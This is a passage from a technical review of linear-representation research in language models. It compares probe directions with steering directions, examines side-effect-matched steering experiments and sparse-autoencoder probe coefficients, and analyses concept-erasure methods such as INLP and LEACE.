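To estimate M without listing thousands of concepts, they assume that for a word picked uniformly from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is independent of its value on another that can vary freely. For two such concepts W and Z, the scores λ̄_W·γ and λ̄_Z·γ are then uncorrelated across the vocabulary, so λ̄_WᵀCλ̄_Z = 0, where C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors. Substituting λ̄ = Mγ̄ gives γ̄_WᵀMCMγ̄_Z = 0. Setting M = C⁻¹ reduces this to γ̄_WᵀC⁻¹γ̄_Z = 0, which is the perpendicularity they wanted.

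Park, Choe and Veitch's derivation doesn't fully determine this inner product. It needs as many mutually independent concepts as the model has dimensions (4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B, which they tested), and it leaves one free parameter per dimension. They set these parameters to one and say they have no principle for doing so. The derivation can still rule out most other inner products, often including the ordinary one.

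Haufe and colleagues also turn a probe into a displacement, called a pattern, but they multiply the probe's weights by the covariance of the activations. The two methods agree for every concept only if that covariance is proportional to C⁻¹.

### Evidence for and against this metric

Park, Choe and Veitch report that in LLaMA-2-7B the causal inner product respects semantic structure, and that directions built from word pairs can be used both to measure concepts and to intervene on them. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts* (2024) extends the approach from pairs to categories such as animals, which appear as simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts).

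Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that random data gives similar results. They formed categories from unrelated words and found simplices there too. They also applied the same change of coordinates to random, untrained unembedding vectors and found the same geometry.

Perpendicularity is weak evidence here because random directions are nearly perpendicular too. Multiplying the unembedding vectors by C^(−1/2) makes the vocabulary vary equally in every direction. With 4,096 dimensions, unrelated directions then have cosines of around 0.016, so unrelated concepts would look perpendicular whether or not the metric captured meaning. Concepts that should not be perpendicular are a better test of the metric. This objection doesn't settle whether C⁻¹γ̄ is a good steering direction.

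*When Language Representations Interact* applies the metric to 28 pairs of languages in three models and finds that the language concepts are largely separable. The same objection applies to the near-zero cosines in that study.

Park, Choe and Veitch have since moved away from a single fixed metric themselves. With Todd Nief, they argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) that the distance between two final activations should reflect how much the predicted probabilities differ, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a small change δ, this divergence is approximately

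½ δᵀC(λ)δ,

where C(λ) is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The earlier covariance C gives every word in the vocabulary equal weight. C(λ) differs from one text to the next, so no single inner product can match it everywhere.

They call adding a probe's weights w directly to an activation a "type mismatch", because a probe is a function of activations, not a displacement. Their alternative, dual steering, adds w to the average unembedding vector under the model's predictions, then finds the activation that produces that new average. For a small step, this moves the activation along C(λ)⁻¹w. They prove that, among all activations with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one that changes the predictions least.

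One experiment in Gemma-3-4B used a probe for third-person verbs on an unfinished sentence. Adding the probe's weights in the usual way shifted some probability to the unrelated word "to" on the way to the target. Dual steering shifted probability directly from words like "maintain" to words like "maintains". The proof covers only vectors that feed directly into the output probabilities, so it provides no metric for the middle layers where most probes are trained.

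### Do perpendicular probes mean independent concepts?

In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained probes for six states that a prompt might induce in a model, including awareness of being evaluated, perceived risk and the assumed expertise of the audience. Across five models, the largest cosine between two probes was 0.25, and the mean absolute cosine was at most about 0.06. They conclude that the six states are structurally independent.

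The baseline supports this less than it seems to, because these probes are more closely aligned than random directions. Activations in Qwen3-14B have 5,120 entries, so the cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 0.014. The cosine between evaluation awareness and intentionality (whether the prompt asks for a strict answer or open exploration) is 0.25, about 18 standard deviations from zero. Nine of the model's 15 pairs have cosines more than two standard deviations from zero. The angles are still all above 75 degrees.

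The small cosines are also weak evidence. In Llama-4-Scout, the audience probe was right 43% of the time, which is below chance, and its cosines with the other five probes all round to 0.00. A probe that has learned nothing will usually be nearly perpendicular to any other probe. Each probe also comes from the layer that suited its concept best, so some cosines compare directions from different layers. In Qwen3-14B, the audience probe comes from a much later layer than most of the others, and all its cosines are 0.02 or less.

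Two probes can be exactly perpendicular even when their concepts are closely linked. Suppose two concepts have mean differences m₁ = (10, 1) and m₂ = (10, −1), and both have within-class covariance diag(10, 1). Their Fisher discriminants, w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (1, −1), are perpendicular. Yet shifting an activation by m₂ raises the first probe's score by w₁·m₂ = 9, almost as much as the increase of w₁·m₁ = 11 from shifting it by m₁.

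The models may resemble this example. Li, Bai and colleagues found that a single component explained 68% to 97% of the variance in the mean differences for the six states. They attribute this component to a shared signal that the prompt has been modified, and think the probes isolate what is specific to each state. The dot products of each probe with the other states' mean differences would test whether the probes do this.

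They also added all six probe vectors at once, expecting each state's behavioural score to rise. Five of the six scores rose in Qwen3-30B, but across all five models only 16 of 30 rose, about what chance would give. Testing independence would require steering a single state and recording the other five scores.

### What to report beside an angle

Adding v changes the probe's score by w·v, regardless of the coordinates used. This product depends on the lengths of both vectors, so v should be the edit as applied, and it helps to express the result in standard deviations of the score within a class. In the earlier example, adding the mean difference raises the score by about 1.4 standard deviations, whether the angle is 78.6 or 89.2 degrees.

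If the angle itself matters, researchers should compare it with the angle expected between random subspaces of the same rank in a space of the same width. They should also report how much an edit changes the output, compared with the same kind of edit in random directions.

Fadnavis and colleagues tested Gemma 2 2B on questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" A probe read the day of the year almost perfectly. They also used gradient descent to find a subspace on which the answers depended. The probe's subspace and the learned one were about 88 degrees apart, no closer than random subspaces. Removing the probe's subspace lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, about as much as removing a random one. Removing the learned subspace, which had rank four, lowered accuracy from 42% to 0%. That drop was over a thousand times the average for random subspaces of the same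 rank.

Most of the evidence for this result comes from the ablations. Fadnavis and colleagues note that a direction perpendicular to the learned subspace could still affect the answer by another route. Their proof that a small cosine limits the effect of an ablation assumes that the output depends only on the learned subspace and that activations vary equally in all directions. If activations vary widely along the removed direction, removing it can still affect the output even when the cosine is small. For example, removing a component of length 50 at a cosine of 0.021 shifts the activation by about 1 along the direction that the output responds to.

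Ordinary ablation also depends on the choice of coordinates. It sets the probe's score to zero by moving the activation along the probe's weight vector. Moving the activation along the mean difference instead could also set the score to zero, but the network might respond quite differently.

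## Do reading and steering favour the same direction in real models?

In nearly all direct comparisons on language models, the direction that reads a concept most accurately steers less well than some other direction. The size of the gap varies a lot with the concept, the text and how the probe was fitted. It also depends on how strongly researchers steer along each direction, so they have to settle that before they can compare directions fairly.

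### Steering at a fixed side effect

Pushing harder along almost any direction changes the output more and does more damage to unrelated text. The mean difference may have outperformed probe weights in Li and colleagues' experiment partly because it was pushed harder. Sadeghi and Becker remove this ambiguity by comparing directions at the same level of side effect, fixed in advance. To measure the side effect, they run the model on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences with and without the edit and average the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two next-token predictions. They set the level to the average that the mean difference produces at a moderate strength, then measure every other direction's steering effect at the strength that produces the same average.

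Giving all the vectors the same length would be simpler, but *SteerCheck* (2026), which also matches directions by their divergence on neutral prompts, explains why that isn't enough. For a small push of length a along a unit vector v,

K ≈ ½a²vᵀFv,

where F is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to a push in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of vᵀFv, and so disturb the model by very different amounts.

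The steering effect of the same push is about a(g·v), where g is the gradient of the output. If the budget is κ, the largest permitted push is a = √(2κ / vᵀFv), and its effect is

√(2κ) · (g·v) / √(vᵀFv).

Suppose that, per unit of length, one direction moves the output by 1 and has vᵀFv = 1, while another moves it by 2 and has vᵀFv = 9. The second has twice the effect at equal length, but if both are scaled to the same side effect, vᵀFv, the first can be three times as long and moves the output 1.5 times as much. To first order, the best direction for a fixed limit on vᵀFv is F⁻¹g. This has the same form as the Fisher discriminant S⁻¹m, but F and g depend on the later layers and replace the class covariance and means.

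Sadeghi and Becker's budgets are small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats, so their results are about weak steering. They also measure the side effect only on neutral sentences, so two directions with the same K could disturb the task text by different amounts.

### From the best probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker test 14 directions. Thirteen are their regularised discriminant w_λ at different values of the penalty λ, and the other is the mean difference m, which w_λ approaches as λ grows. They express λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, because the scale of activations varies widely between models. At λ = τ, the covariance correction and the penalty have equal weight.

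The models are the instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each probed and steered at a layer slightly before the middle. For truthfulness, the probe reads activations on TruthfulQA questions followed by true or false answers, and steering should widen the gap in log-likelihood between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, the probe reads activations on Yelp reviews, and steering should raise the odds of words like "great" over words like "terrible" after "Overall, the experience was".

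The best probes were near λ = τ and had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. The best steering directions were at larger values of the penalty λ in all six combinations of concept and model. The table gives the range of λ within one standard error of the best result for probing and for steering. Its last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ as a fraction of the mean difference's effect, first with the main texts and then in a control with matched texts.

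| Concept | Model | Best for reading | Best for steering | Effect at λ = τ | With matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | τ–3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 1.00 | 0.54 |

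For truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen, steering along a nearly optimal probe has at most a quarter of the effect of steering along the mean difference. The directions at this end of the family have a cosine of 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. They disturb neutral text less per unit of length, so the budget allows steering vectors 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, but that isn't enough to make up for the angle.

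Gemma shows the opposite failure. Its mean-difference direction classifies both concepts only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, yet it steers both. Selecting directions by classification performance would therefore have excluded it.

When this comparison was repeated at ten depths in each model, steering favoured directions nearer the mean difference in 59 of 60 cases. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of LLaMA, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. The two ranges overlapped in four of the 59, which the paper's rule allows, and were fully separate in the other 55. The 60 results aren't independent, since they come from two concepts in three models and neighbouring layers hold similar activations, but this count would still be hard to get by chance.

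Sadeghi and Becker measured changes in likelihood, which may not change the model's output. The likelihood gap between a true and a false answer can widen without changing which one the model ranks higher.

### Why the best direction for sentiment moves

Steering works best at larger penalties than reading does. This result is robust, but the exact optimum is much less stable. For sentiment, directions between the best probe and the mean difference initially looked best. Sadeghi and Becker picked the best of these on half of the held-out reviews and tested it on the other half, where it steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference.

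Much of this gain came from a mismatch between the probe's texts and the steering prompts. The probe used the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the phrase about the overall experience. When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts, the gain disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also became much worse at steering, as the table shows. A mean difference taken from long reviews probably contains components that help little at the end of a short prompt, and the covariance correction may have removed some of them.

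Matching the texts had the reverse effect on truthfulness in Gemma, where the direction at λ = τ now steered 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference. This control also removed an instruction from the prompt. The mean difference's effect fell from 0.56 to 0.19 nats, while the other direction's fell from about 0.36 to 0.25. A ratio above one can therefore mean that the mean difference steers less strongly than before, so the absolute effects are worth reporting too.

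For truthfulness, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference at some layers but not at others. Rotating the activation toward a direction, instead of adding a vector, also made intermediate directions look better for truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen. That comparison was unfair despite the side-effect budget, because for those directions in particular, the rotation acted more strongly on the task texts than on the neutral ones. In all four cases where rotation reached the budget, the best steering directions were still closer to the mean difference than the best probes were.

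### Carrying directions to another model

If two models represent a concept similarly, a direction from one should work in the other. Sadeghi and Becker tested this for every ordered pair of their three models. They fitted a linear map M from model A's activations to model B's on neutral text, and a separate map N from B's to A's.

Steering vectors and probes transfer from model A to model B by different rules, as they would under a change of coordinates. A steering vector v becomes Mv, while a probe w becomes Nᵀw because A's activation is roughly N times B's.

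The carried probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probes. The carried mean differences had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 cases. AUROC overstates how well the probes carried over, so this gap does not establish that models agree more on how to read a concept than on how to change it. AUROC is so close to its ceiling here that a probe can lose a third of the separation between the classes, measured in standard deviations, and still keep about 85% of its above-chance AUROC. Measured by that separation, the carried probes kept 65% to 79%, and the mean differences did worse than the probes in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts much less well than the neutral ones, and this poorer fit may account for part of the steering loss. By the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set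 in advance, 9 of the 12 cases were inconclusive.

The controls are more convincing than the headline comparison. When Sadeghi and Becker used the rule for displacements to carry Gemma's mean differences into the other two models, the vectors had 62% to 81% of the steering effect of the target model's own. The same vectors had between −13% and 7% when carried over by the rule for probes, so treating a steering vector as a probe can remove nearly all of its effect.

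The angles between vectors again predicted steering strength poorly. The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet steered about 70% as strongly as it did. Gemma's mean difference is barely useful for reading sentiment, and Sadeghi and Becker suggest that most of its length lies along directions unrelated to sentiment. Two vectors can differ along those directions and still push the output the same way.

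### Choosing a probe's penalty by intervention loss

Emneby and colleagues start from the same family of directions and ask how to choose a probe's penalty when the probe will be used for editing. The usual method is to keep the penalty whose probe predicts best on held-out data. They instead fit a probe at each of about a dozen penalties, make the edit with each one, and keep the penalty with the lowest intervention loss, which is the squared difference between the output after the edit and the output the edit should have produced.

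This requires knowing the right output. In their small transformer, the target is the set of probabilities for the random process's three hidden states, given the symbols so far. Each set implies an exact prediction for the next symbol, so they can steer the network toward a chosen set and check its prediction against that one.

In Llama-2-7B, the target is a person's year of birth. The prompt is a name followed by "was born in 19", and the model's next digit gives the decade. For two people, Emneby and colleagues replace the first person's component along the probe direction with the second person's, at layer 8 on the last token of the name. They then compare the model's average predicted decade with the second person's actual decade.

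They use distributed alignment search to learn a reference direction (a plane in the toy network) by minimising the intervention loss directly. The table shows angles measured from this reference.

| Task | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy process | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy process | Ridge, chosen by intervention | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
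| Toy process | Learned by intervention | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Birth year | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Birth year | Ridge, chosen by intervention | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Birth year | Learned by intervention | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.3 | 0° |

In the toy network, the ridge probe's prediction error is 42 times that of least squares, but its intervention loss is 110 times lower. On birth years, least squares has an intervention loss of 13.7, the same as with no edit. The ridge probe roughly halves that loss and comes close to the reference, although causal information was used only to choose it from a dozen probes fitted for prediction.

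The target for birth years has a variance of one, so each probe loss equals the share of variance left unexplained. Least squares explains 93% of the variance, the ridge probe 75%, and the learned direction 31%. For editing, the learned direction works best, followed by the ridge probe and then least squares.

Emneby and colleagues tested whether the least-squares probe had found something that the network uses, but spread over so many directions that no single one has an effect. In Llama, they ran the learned search inside the span of the 100 principal components with the largest least-squares weights. Those components hold about a third of the squared weight, and the search found no direction in their span that changed the output. It also found none in the toy network, where seven components held over 99.9% of the squared weight.

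In Llama, a held-out test would have revealed the problem with the least-squares probe, because its loss rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's loss stayed near 0.28. But the toy network showed that a held-out test doesn't always reveal the problem.

These edits give far less than complete control. After square roots are taken, the typical error in the predicted decade falls from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with the ridge probe and 2.5 with the learned direction. Emneby and colleagues also fitted and scored everything in the table on the same data. They used one language model and numerical targets, whereas most probes in practice are logistic classifiers.

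### When the penalty is too large

As the penalty increases, the intervention loss in both networks falls to a minimum and then rises, while the probe loss rises throughout. In Llama, the ridge direction turns steadily toward the learned direction until about the best penalty, where the intervention loss is lowest, and then turns away. In the toy network, the angle between the two directions doesn't grow again past the best penalty, although the intervention loss does.

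As the penalty grows without limit, the ridge weights become proportional to each component's covariance with the target. For a yes-or-no label, these weights give the mean difference, and for a numerical target they give its counterpart. The best penalty here stops short of that limit, much as the best directions for sentiment did in Sadeghi and Becker's main runs. Both studies favour a larger penalty than one chosen for prediction alone, but neither supports always using the largest.

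A high-variance component may be part of the problem in Llama. The largest principal component at layer 8 has a variance of 25,570, or a standard deviation of 160. With 8,000 prompts, a component like this would typically have a covariance of about 1.8 with the target by chance, even if it were unrelated to birth year. A component with a variance of one can't have a covariance above one, even if it predicts birth year perfectly. At a very large penalty, the irrelevant component could therefore get more weight than the perfect one. But at the penalty that Emneby and colleagues selected, the ridge formula still divides by a component's variance when it is large, and the selected probe largely ignores this component.

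### Why an average of probes steered well

*How Language Models Choose Sides* seems to report the opposite result. It studies conflicts between the system prompt and the user, such as when one asks for JSON and the other for plain text. Llama-3.1-8B usually follows the user. Without steering, it followed the system prompt in 13.2% of its usable answers on four such conflicts. Steering along the average of four logistic probes, one trained on each conflict, raised this to 53.0%. Steering along the paper's "IID mass-mean" direction raised it to only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition.

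This direction is a Fisher discriminant with a penalty of only 10⁻⁶, although its name suggests the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker used the same model at a nearby layer, where τ was about 0.01, so a penalty of 10⁻⁶ would be around a ten-thousandth of τ. Their smallest penalty was ten times larger, and truthfulness directions at the low-penalty end of their family had almost no steering effect, so the poor result is what we would expect from their study. *How Language Models Choose Sides* computed the plain mean difference as a probe but did not steer with it, so the paper leaves open whether it would have beaten the average.

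At a strength of 5, the four probes reached between 11% and 26% individually, and their average reached 39.5%. The average may have done better because the probes share a direction that represents whose instruction wins, and averaging reduces the parts specific to JSON or verb tenses. If each probe had a cosine of 0.5 with the shared direction, and their remaining parts were perpendicular to one another, their average would have a cosine of 0.76 with the shared direction.

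But the average might also work because it combines four separate edits, one suited to each conflict. Each single probe had to steer all four conflicts, including three it wasn't trained on. Testing each probe on its own conflict, and the average on a fifth, would help distinguish these explanations. A single logistic probe trained on all the conflicts also steered less well than the average, even though the two directions were close. The paper's explanation is that the conflicts with the largest shifts in activation dominated the pooled probe.

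The 53% figure needs some care. The paper filtered out broken answers and calculated compliance among the rest, rather than matching steering strengths by side effect. The filtering was necessary because 98.3% of the answers in one setting were repetition loops. Each conflict was tested in both directions, and six of the eight cases exceeded 65% while two barely moved. One automatic check also counted an answer as present tense if it contained few past-tense verbs, so some answers passed by switching to the future tense.

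### Probe coefficients for sparse-autoencoder features

Even when the direction is fixed, probing can give a wrong estimate of how much an edit along it will change the model's behaviour. This matters for sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which ones are active when it occurs, and then steer with them or switch them off.

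Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether probe coefficients predict the effects of steering in GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as naming a country's capital. For each feature, they regressed the log-probability of the right answer on how strongly the final token's activation pointed along the feature. The slope is the probe coefficient, which predicts how much the output should change if the activation is pushed along the feature. They compared this prediction with the average gradient along the same direction, and then with the actual change when they pushed the activation.

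For small pushes, the gradient predicted the response almost exactly. The probe coefficients were far too large. Among features chosen for their large coefficients, the actual response was typically between 0.25% and 0.76% of the predicted response, depending on the model.

Guo and colleagues give a simple example of how this can happen. Suppose two coordinates are always equal in natural text, and the output depends only on the second. A regression on the first coordinate gives a slope of 1, because the output rises whenever that coordinate does. But changing the first coordinate alone has no effect on the output. In a language model, many other directions change along with any one feature, and the feature's regression coefficient includes all their effects. Guo and colleagues prove that the gap has two further sources. The output can respond to a small push differently from how it varies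 between prompts, and when the edit is an ablation, its size can vary with the model's sensitivity to it.

The probe often gets the sign of a feature's effect wrong as well. Guo and colleagues switched off single features and looked at the cases where the output changed. The gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of these cases, while the probe did so in only 17% to 35%. The probe scored worse than guessing partly because it reads only the final token. It therefore predicts no change for a feature that is active only on earlier tokens, and they counted predictions of no change as wrong.

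The samples were also small. Guo and colleagues computed each coefficient within groups of three to eleven prompts to hold the answer and prompt length constant. Differences among eleven activations span at most ten dimensions, and the steering directions lay almost entirely outside that span. A model could respond in any way to a push along those directions and still produce the same outputs on the observed prompts. More prompts would reduce this problem, but a regression slope would still not measure the effect of an edit.

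The difference affects which features one would pick for steering. In 28 comparisons, the feature with the largest gradient had the largest steering effect 16 times, while the feature with the largest probe coefficient had it once. These interventions were as large as the feature's highest natural activation, which is about the largest size at which the gradient predicts the effect reliably. At five times that size, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most features.

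## How many directions carry a concept, and what does removing one show?

To make a two-valued concept unreadable to any ordinary linear probe, it is enough to remove one direction, the difference between the means of the two classes. Researchers often try to remove a concept by training a probe, ablating its direction, and training another probe on what is left. The new probe often succeeds, even for a two-valued concept, and they can repeat this for dozens of rounds. These rounds don't show that the network spreads the concept over dozens of directions, because each one removes a probe direction rather than the mean difference.

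### Ablating the probe direction or the mean difference

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the difference between the class means is m = (2, 2). The noise within each class is Gaussian and independent across coordinates, with variances of 1 and 4. The Fisher discriminant is (2/1, 2/4) = (2, 0.5), which is parallel to w = (4, 1). Along w, the class averages differ by 10 and the scores within each class have a variance of 16 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 20. The gap is 2.24 standard deviations, so AUROC is 0.94.

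Ablating w leaves only the perpendicular direction (1, −4). The class averages along it differ by 2 − 8 = −6, and the variance is 1 + 16 × 4 = 65. That is a gap of 0.74 standard deviations, so a probe trained on the ablated activations still has an AUROC of 0.70.

Ablating m instead leaves the direction (1, −1), along which the class averages differ by 2 − 2 = 0. AUROC is 0.5. The two classes also have the same spread in this direction, so no information about the concept remains.

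In any number of dimensions, a score v·h separates the class averages by v·m, where m is the difference between those averages. Ablating m leaves only scores with v perpendicular to m, and the two classes have equal averages on all of them. Ablating w leaves only scores with v perpendicular to w, and some of these still separate the averages unless w and m are parallel.

If two classes have the same average activation, a linear probe trained with a convex loss, such as logistic loss, can do no better than ignoring the activation and predicting how common each class is. Because the probe is linear, both classes also have the same average score. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within each class is at least the loss at that average score, so giving every example that score would do at least as well.

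### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and others introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP) in 2020, as a way to remove protected attributes such as gender from a network's activations. It has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept from the activations.
2. Project the activations onto the space perpendicular to the classifier's weights.
3. Repeat on the projected activations until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value.

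The final edit is h′ = h − Ph, where P projects onto the subspace spanned by all the removed directions.

In the example, INLP removes the direction (4, 1) in its first round. The next probe has an AUROC of 0.70, so INLP also removes (1, −4), which deletes the whole space even though a single ablation could have erased the concept.

Suppose two Gaussian classes have the same covariance S, their means differ by m, and every INLP probe is an exact Fisher discriminant. Each new probe v then satisfies Sv = m + u, where u is some combination of the directions already removed, so the directions removed after k rounds span S⁻¹m, S⁻²m, ..., S⁻ᵏm. INLP finishes only when this span contains m, which takes as many rounds as there are different variances among the principal directions of S along which the class means differ. With equal variances, one round is enough. If all 4,096 principal directions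 of a layer had different variances and the means differed along each of them, exact INLP would need 4,096 rounds, although in practice researchers stop once accuracy is near chance. INLP can therefore need many rounds entirely because of uneven noise around a single mean difference.

### Spectral attribute removal, LEACE and RLACE

Spectral attribute removal (Shao et al., 2023) uses the covariance between the activations and the label. For a binary label, this covariance is a multiple of the mean difference m, so removing its direction is the same as ablating m.

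A concept with more values can need more directions. For 28 professions, the method computes the covariance between the representation and an indicator variable for each profession. Every person has exactly one profession, so the 28 covariance vectors sum to zero and span at most 27 directions. The method removes all of these directions.

LEACE, which Belrose and others also published in 2023, makes the same information unreadable while moving the activations as little as possible. It first rescales the activations to vary equally in all directions, then removes the covariance with the label and undoes the rescaling. For a binary concept this simplifies to

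h′ = h − m (w·(h − μ)) / (w·m),

where μ is the average activation and w is the Fisher discriminant. LEACE reads the activation along the probe direction and subtracts along the mean difference. In the example, an activation with h − μ = (3, 1) has a score of 13, and w·m is 10. LEACE subtracts 1.3m = (2.6, 2.6), which leaves (0.4, −1.6), whereas ablating m leaves (1, −1). With classes of equal size, the mean squared distance that the activations move is 3.6 for LEACE and 4.5 for ablating m.

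Ablating w also makes the old probe's score constant, but the class averages still differ by (−0.35, 1.41), which a new probe can detect.

RLACE, from 2022, treats erasure as a game between two players. One trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, and the other chooses a projection of fixed rank to maximize the classifier's loss. The result depends on the classifier and loss used.

### Five ways to find the subspace

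In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) compared five ways of finding a concept's subspace. They used BERT, a text model, to embed short biographies labelled with gender and profession, and HuBERT, a speech model, to embed audio frames labelled with the speech sound and the speaker. They used one part of the data to find the subspace, a second to train a new probe after removing that subspace, and a third to test the new probe. The table shows the new probe's accuracy in percent.

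| Subspace removed | Gender | Profession | Speech sound | Speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 74.7 | 87.8 | 79.9 |
| Logistic probe weights | 98.7 | 63.8 | 85.6 | 63.0 |
| Fisher discriminants | 99.0 | 63.0 | 86.0 | 63.6 |
| Class averages | 58.2 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 54.3 |
| Covariance with the label | 58.6 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 54.4 |
| LEACE | 58.6 | 30.0 | 29.6 | 54.4 |
| Always guessing the most common value | 53.5 | 30.0 | 7.8 | 2.7 |

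The results for gender are much like the two-coordinate example. Removing either probe's direction leaves accuracy at about 99%, while removing the directions found by the methods based on averages or covariance lowers it close to the baseline. For all five methods, a probe given only the removed subspace predicts gender with at least 99.1% accuracy. High accuracy inside a subspace therefore doesn't show that the rest of the activation lacks the concept.

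The rows for LEACE and the label covariance match because both edits leave exactly the same linear scores readable, those perpendicular to the differences between class averages. But the subspaces they remove differ in content. A probe identifies speech sounds with 82.6% accuracy from LEACE's subspace and 76.6% from the covariance subspace. The Fisher subspace gives 82.5%, as expected, because LEACE reads along the same directions.

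Speaker identity is much harder to remove because the test used different speakers from those used to find the subspace. The averages of 40 speakers don't determine where a new speaker's average will lie. With 1,172 speakers and a subspace of 40 dimensions, LEACE reduced accuracy on new speakers to 39.7%. Removing 700 of the 768 dimensions reduced it to 3.7% but raised the error rate for speech sounds from 12.2% to 36.6%.

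Even for a binary concept, removing an imprecisely estimated direction can leave much of the concept's information in the activations. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, simulated activations with 1,024 independent coordinates and a label that depended only on the first. After they removed a mean difference estimated from 100 examples, a new probe still reached an AUROC of 0.88. With 8,000 examples, it reached 0.57. At 100 examples, the small errors in the other 1,023 coordinates together form a vector about four times as long as the true mean difference, so the estimate typically points about 76 degrees away from the true direction. At 8,000 examples, the angle is about 24 degrees. A new probe's success after such an edit therefore isn't evidence that the concept has a second direction.

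### The number of rounds depends on the coordinates

Some researchers have treated the number of INLP rounds as the dimension of a concept. Jin and colleagues cite a study that inferred from tens of successful probes that video models spread physical variables over many directions. They prove that this inference fails, because an invertible change of coordinates can alter the count while preserving all the information in the activations.

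Their proof uses two independent Gaussian variables, s and n. The label is the sign of s, and the activation is

x = (s + an, n),

where a is a fixed number. If a is zero, the best linear probe reads the first coordinate. Removing it leaves only n, which has no information about the label, so one round is enough.

If a is 1, the first coordinate is s + n and the second is n. The best probe is (1, −1), as in the heartbeat example from Haufe and colleagues. Removing that direction leaves (1, 1), along which the activation's score is s + 2n. A new probe can still predict the label from this score, so INLP needs another round.

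The mean difference lies along (1, 0) for every value of a, so removing the first coordinate always erases the label. Removing one direction is therefore enough in both coordinate systems, but the number that INLP removes rises from one to two. Jin and colleagues prove this for ridge regression with any finite penalty. For targets with two components, such as the sine and cosine of an angle, a similar construction raises INLP's count from two to four.

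Stretching the activations can change the number of directions INLP removes by more when there are more dimensions. In a test with eight dimensions and a target that needed only two, INLP removed two directions when the activations varied equally in every direction. After stretching that made the largest singular value at least three times the smallest, INLP removed all eight in every trial. When the activations were rescaled by their covariance before each projection, INLP again removed only two, because rescaling makes the probe direction parallel to the covariance between the activations and the target.

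Jin and colleagues also stretched the activations of V-JEPA 2, a video model, and probed them for whether a hand is touching an object. After they removed ten directions in the original coordinates, a probe had an AUROC of 0.60. When they applied a tenfold stretch and standardised each coordinate before removing ten directions, the AUROC was 0.79. Rotations, which preserve angles, didn't change the result. These were exploratory tests on data they had already used to make other choices, but the proof doesn't depend on them.

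### Truth and polarity

Researchers may need more than one direction to remove even a two-valued concept from several kinds of text separately. For example, *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports that several language models separate true from false statements in a plane, and that the direction of the separation depends on the statement's polarity (whether it is affirmative or negated).

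Write τ = 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p = 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In their model, the part of the average activation that depends on truth is

τt_G + τp t_P.

The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is a direction along which truth has opposite effects in affirmative and negated statements. The difference between the true and false averages is 2(t_G + t_P) for affirmative statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can learn to rely on t_P and fail on negated statements. The association feature that Marks and Tegmark proposed for their city statements would behave the same way.

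In a balanced mixture of affirmative and negated statements, the two t_P terms cancel and the mean difference is 2t_G. Removing t_G therefore makes truth unreadable to a linear probe trained on the mixture. But as long as t_P isn't parallel to t_G, a linear probe trained only on affirmative statements or only on negated ones can still read truth from what is left of t_P, though the two probes need opposite signs. Removing t_P as well prevents both probes from reading truth.

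After t_G is removed, a nonlinear probe could still read truth from the mixture by reversing the sign of its reading for negated statements, provided the activations also contain the statement's polarity. Linear erasure doesn't prevent this, and it doesn't hide a concept that changes the spread of activations without changing their average. A 2022 extension of RLACE targeted nonlinear classifiers, but its protection against one kind of classifier did not carry over to another.

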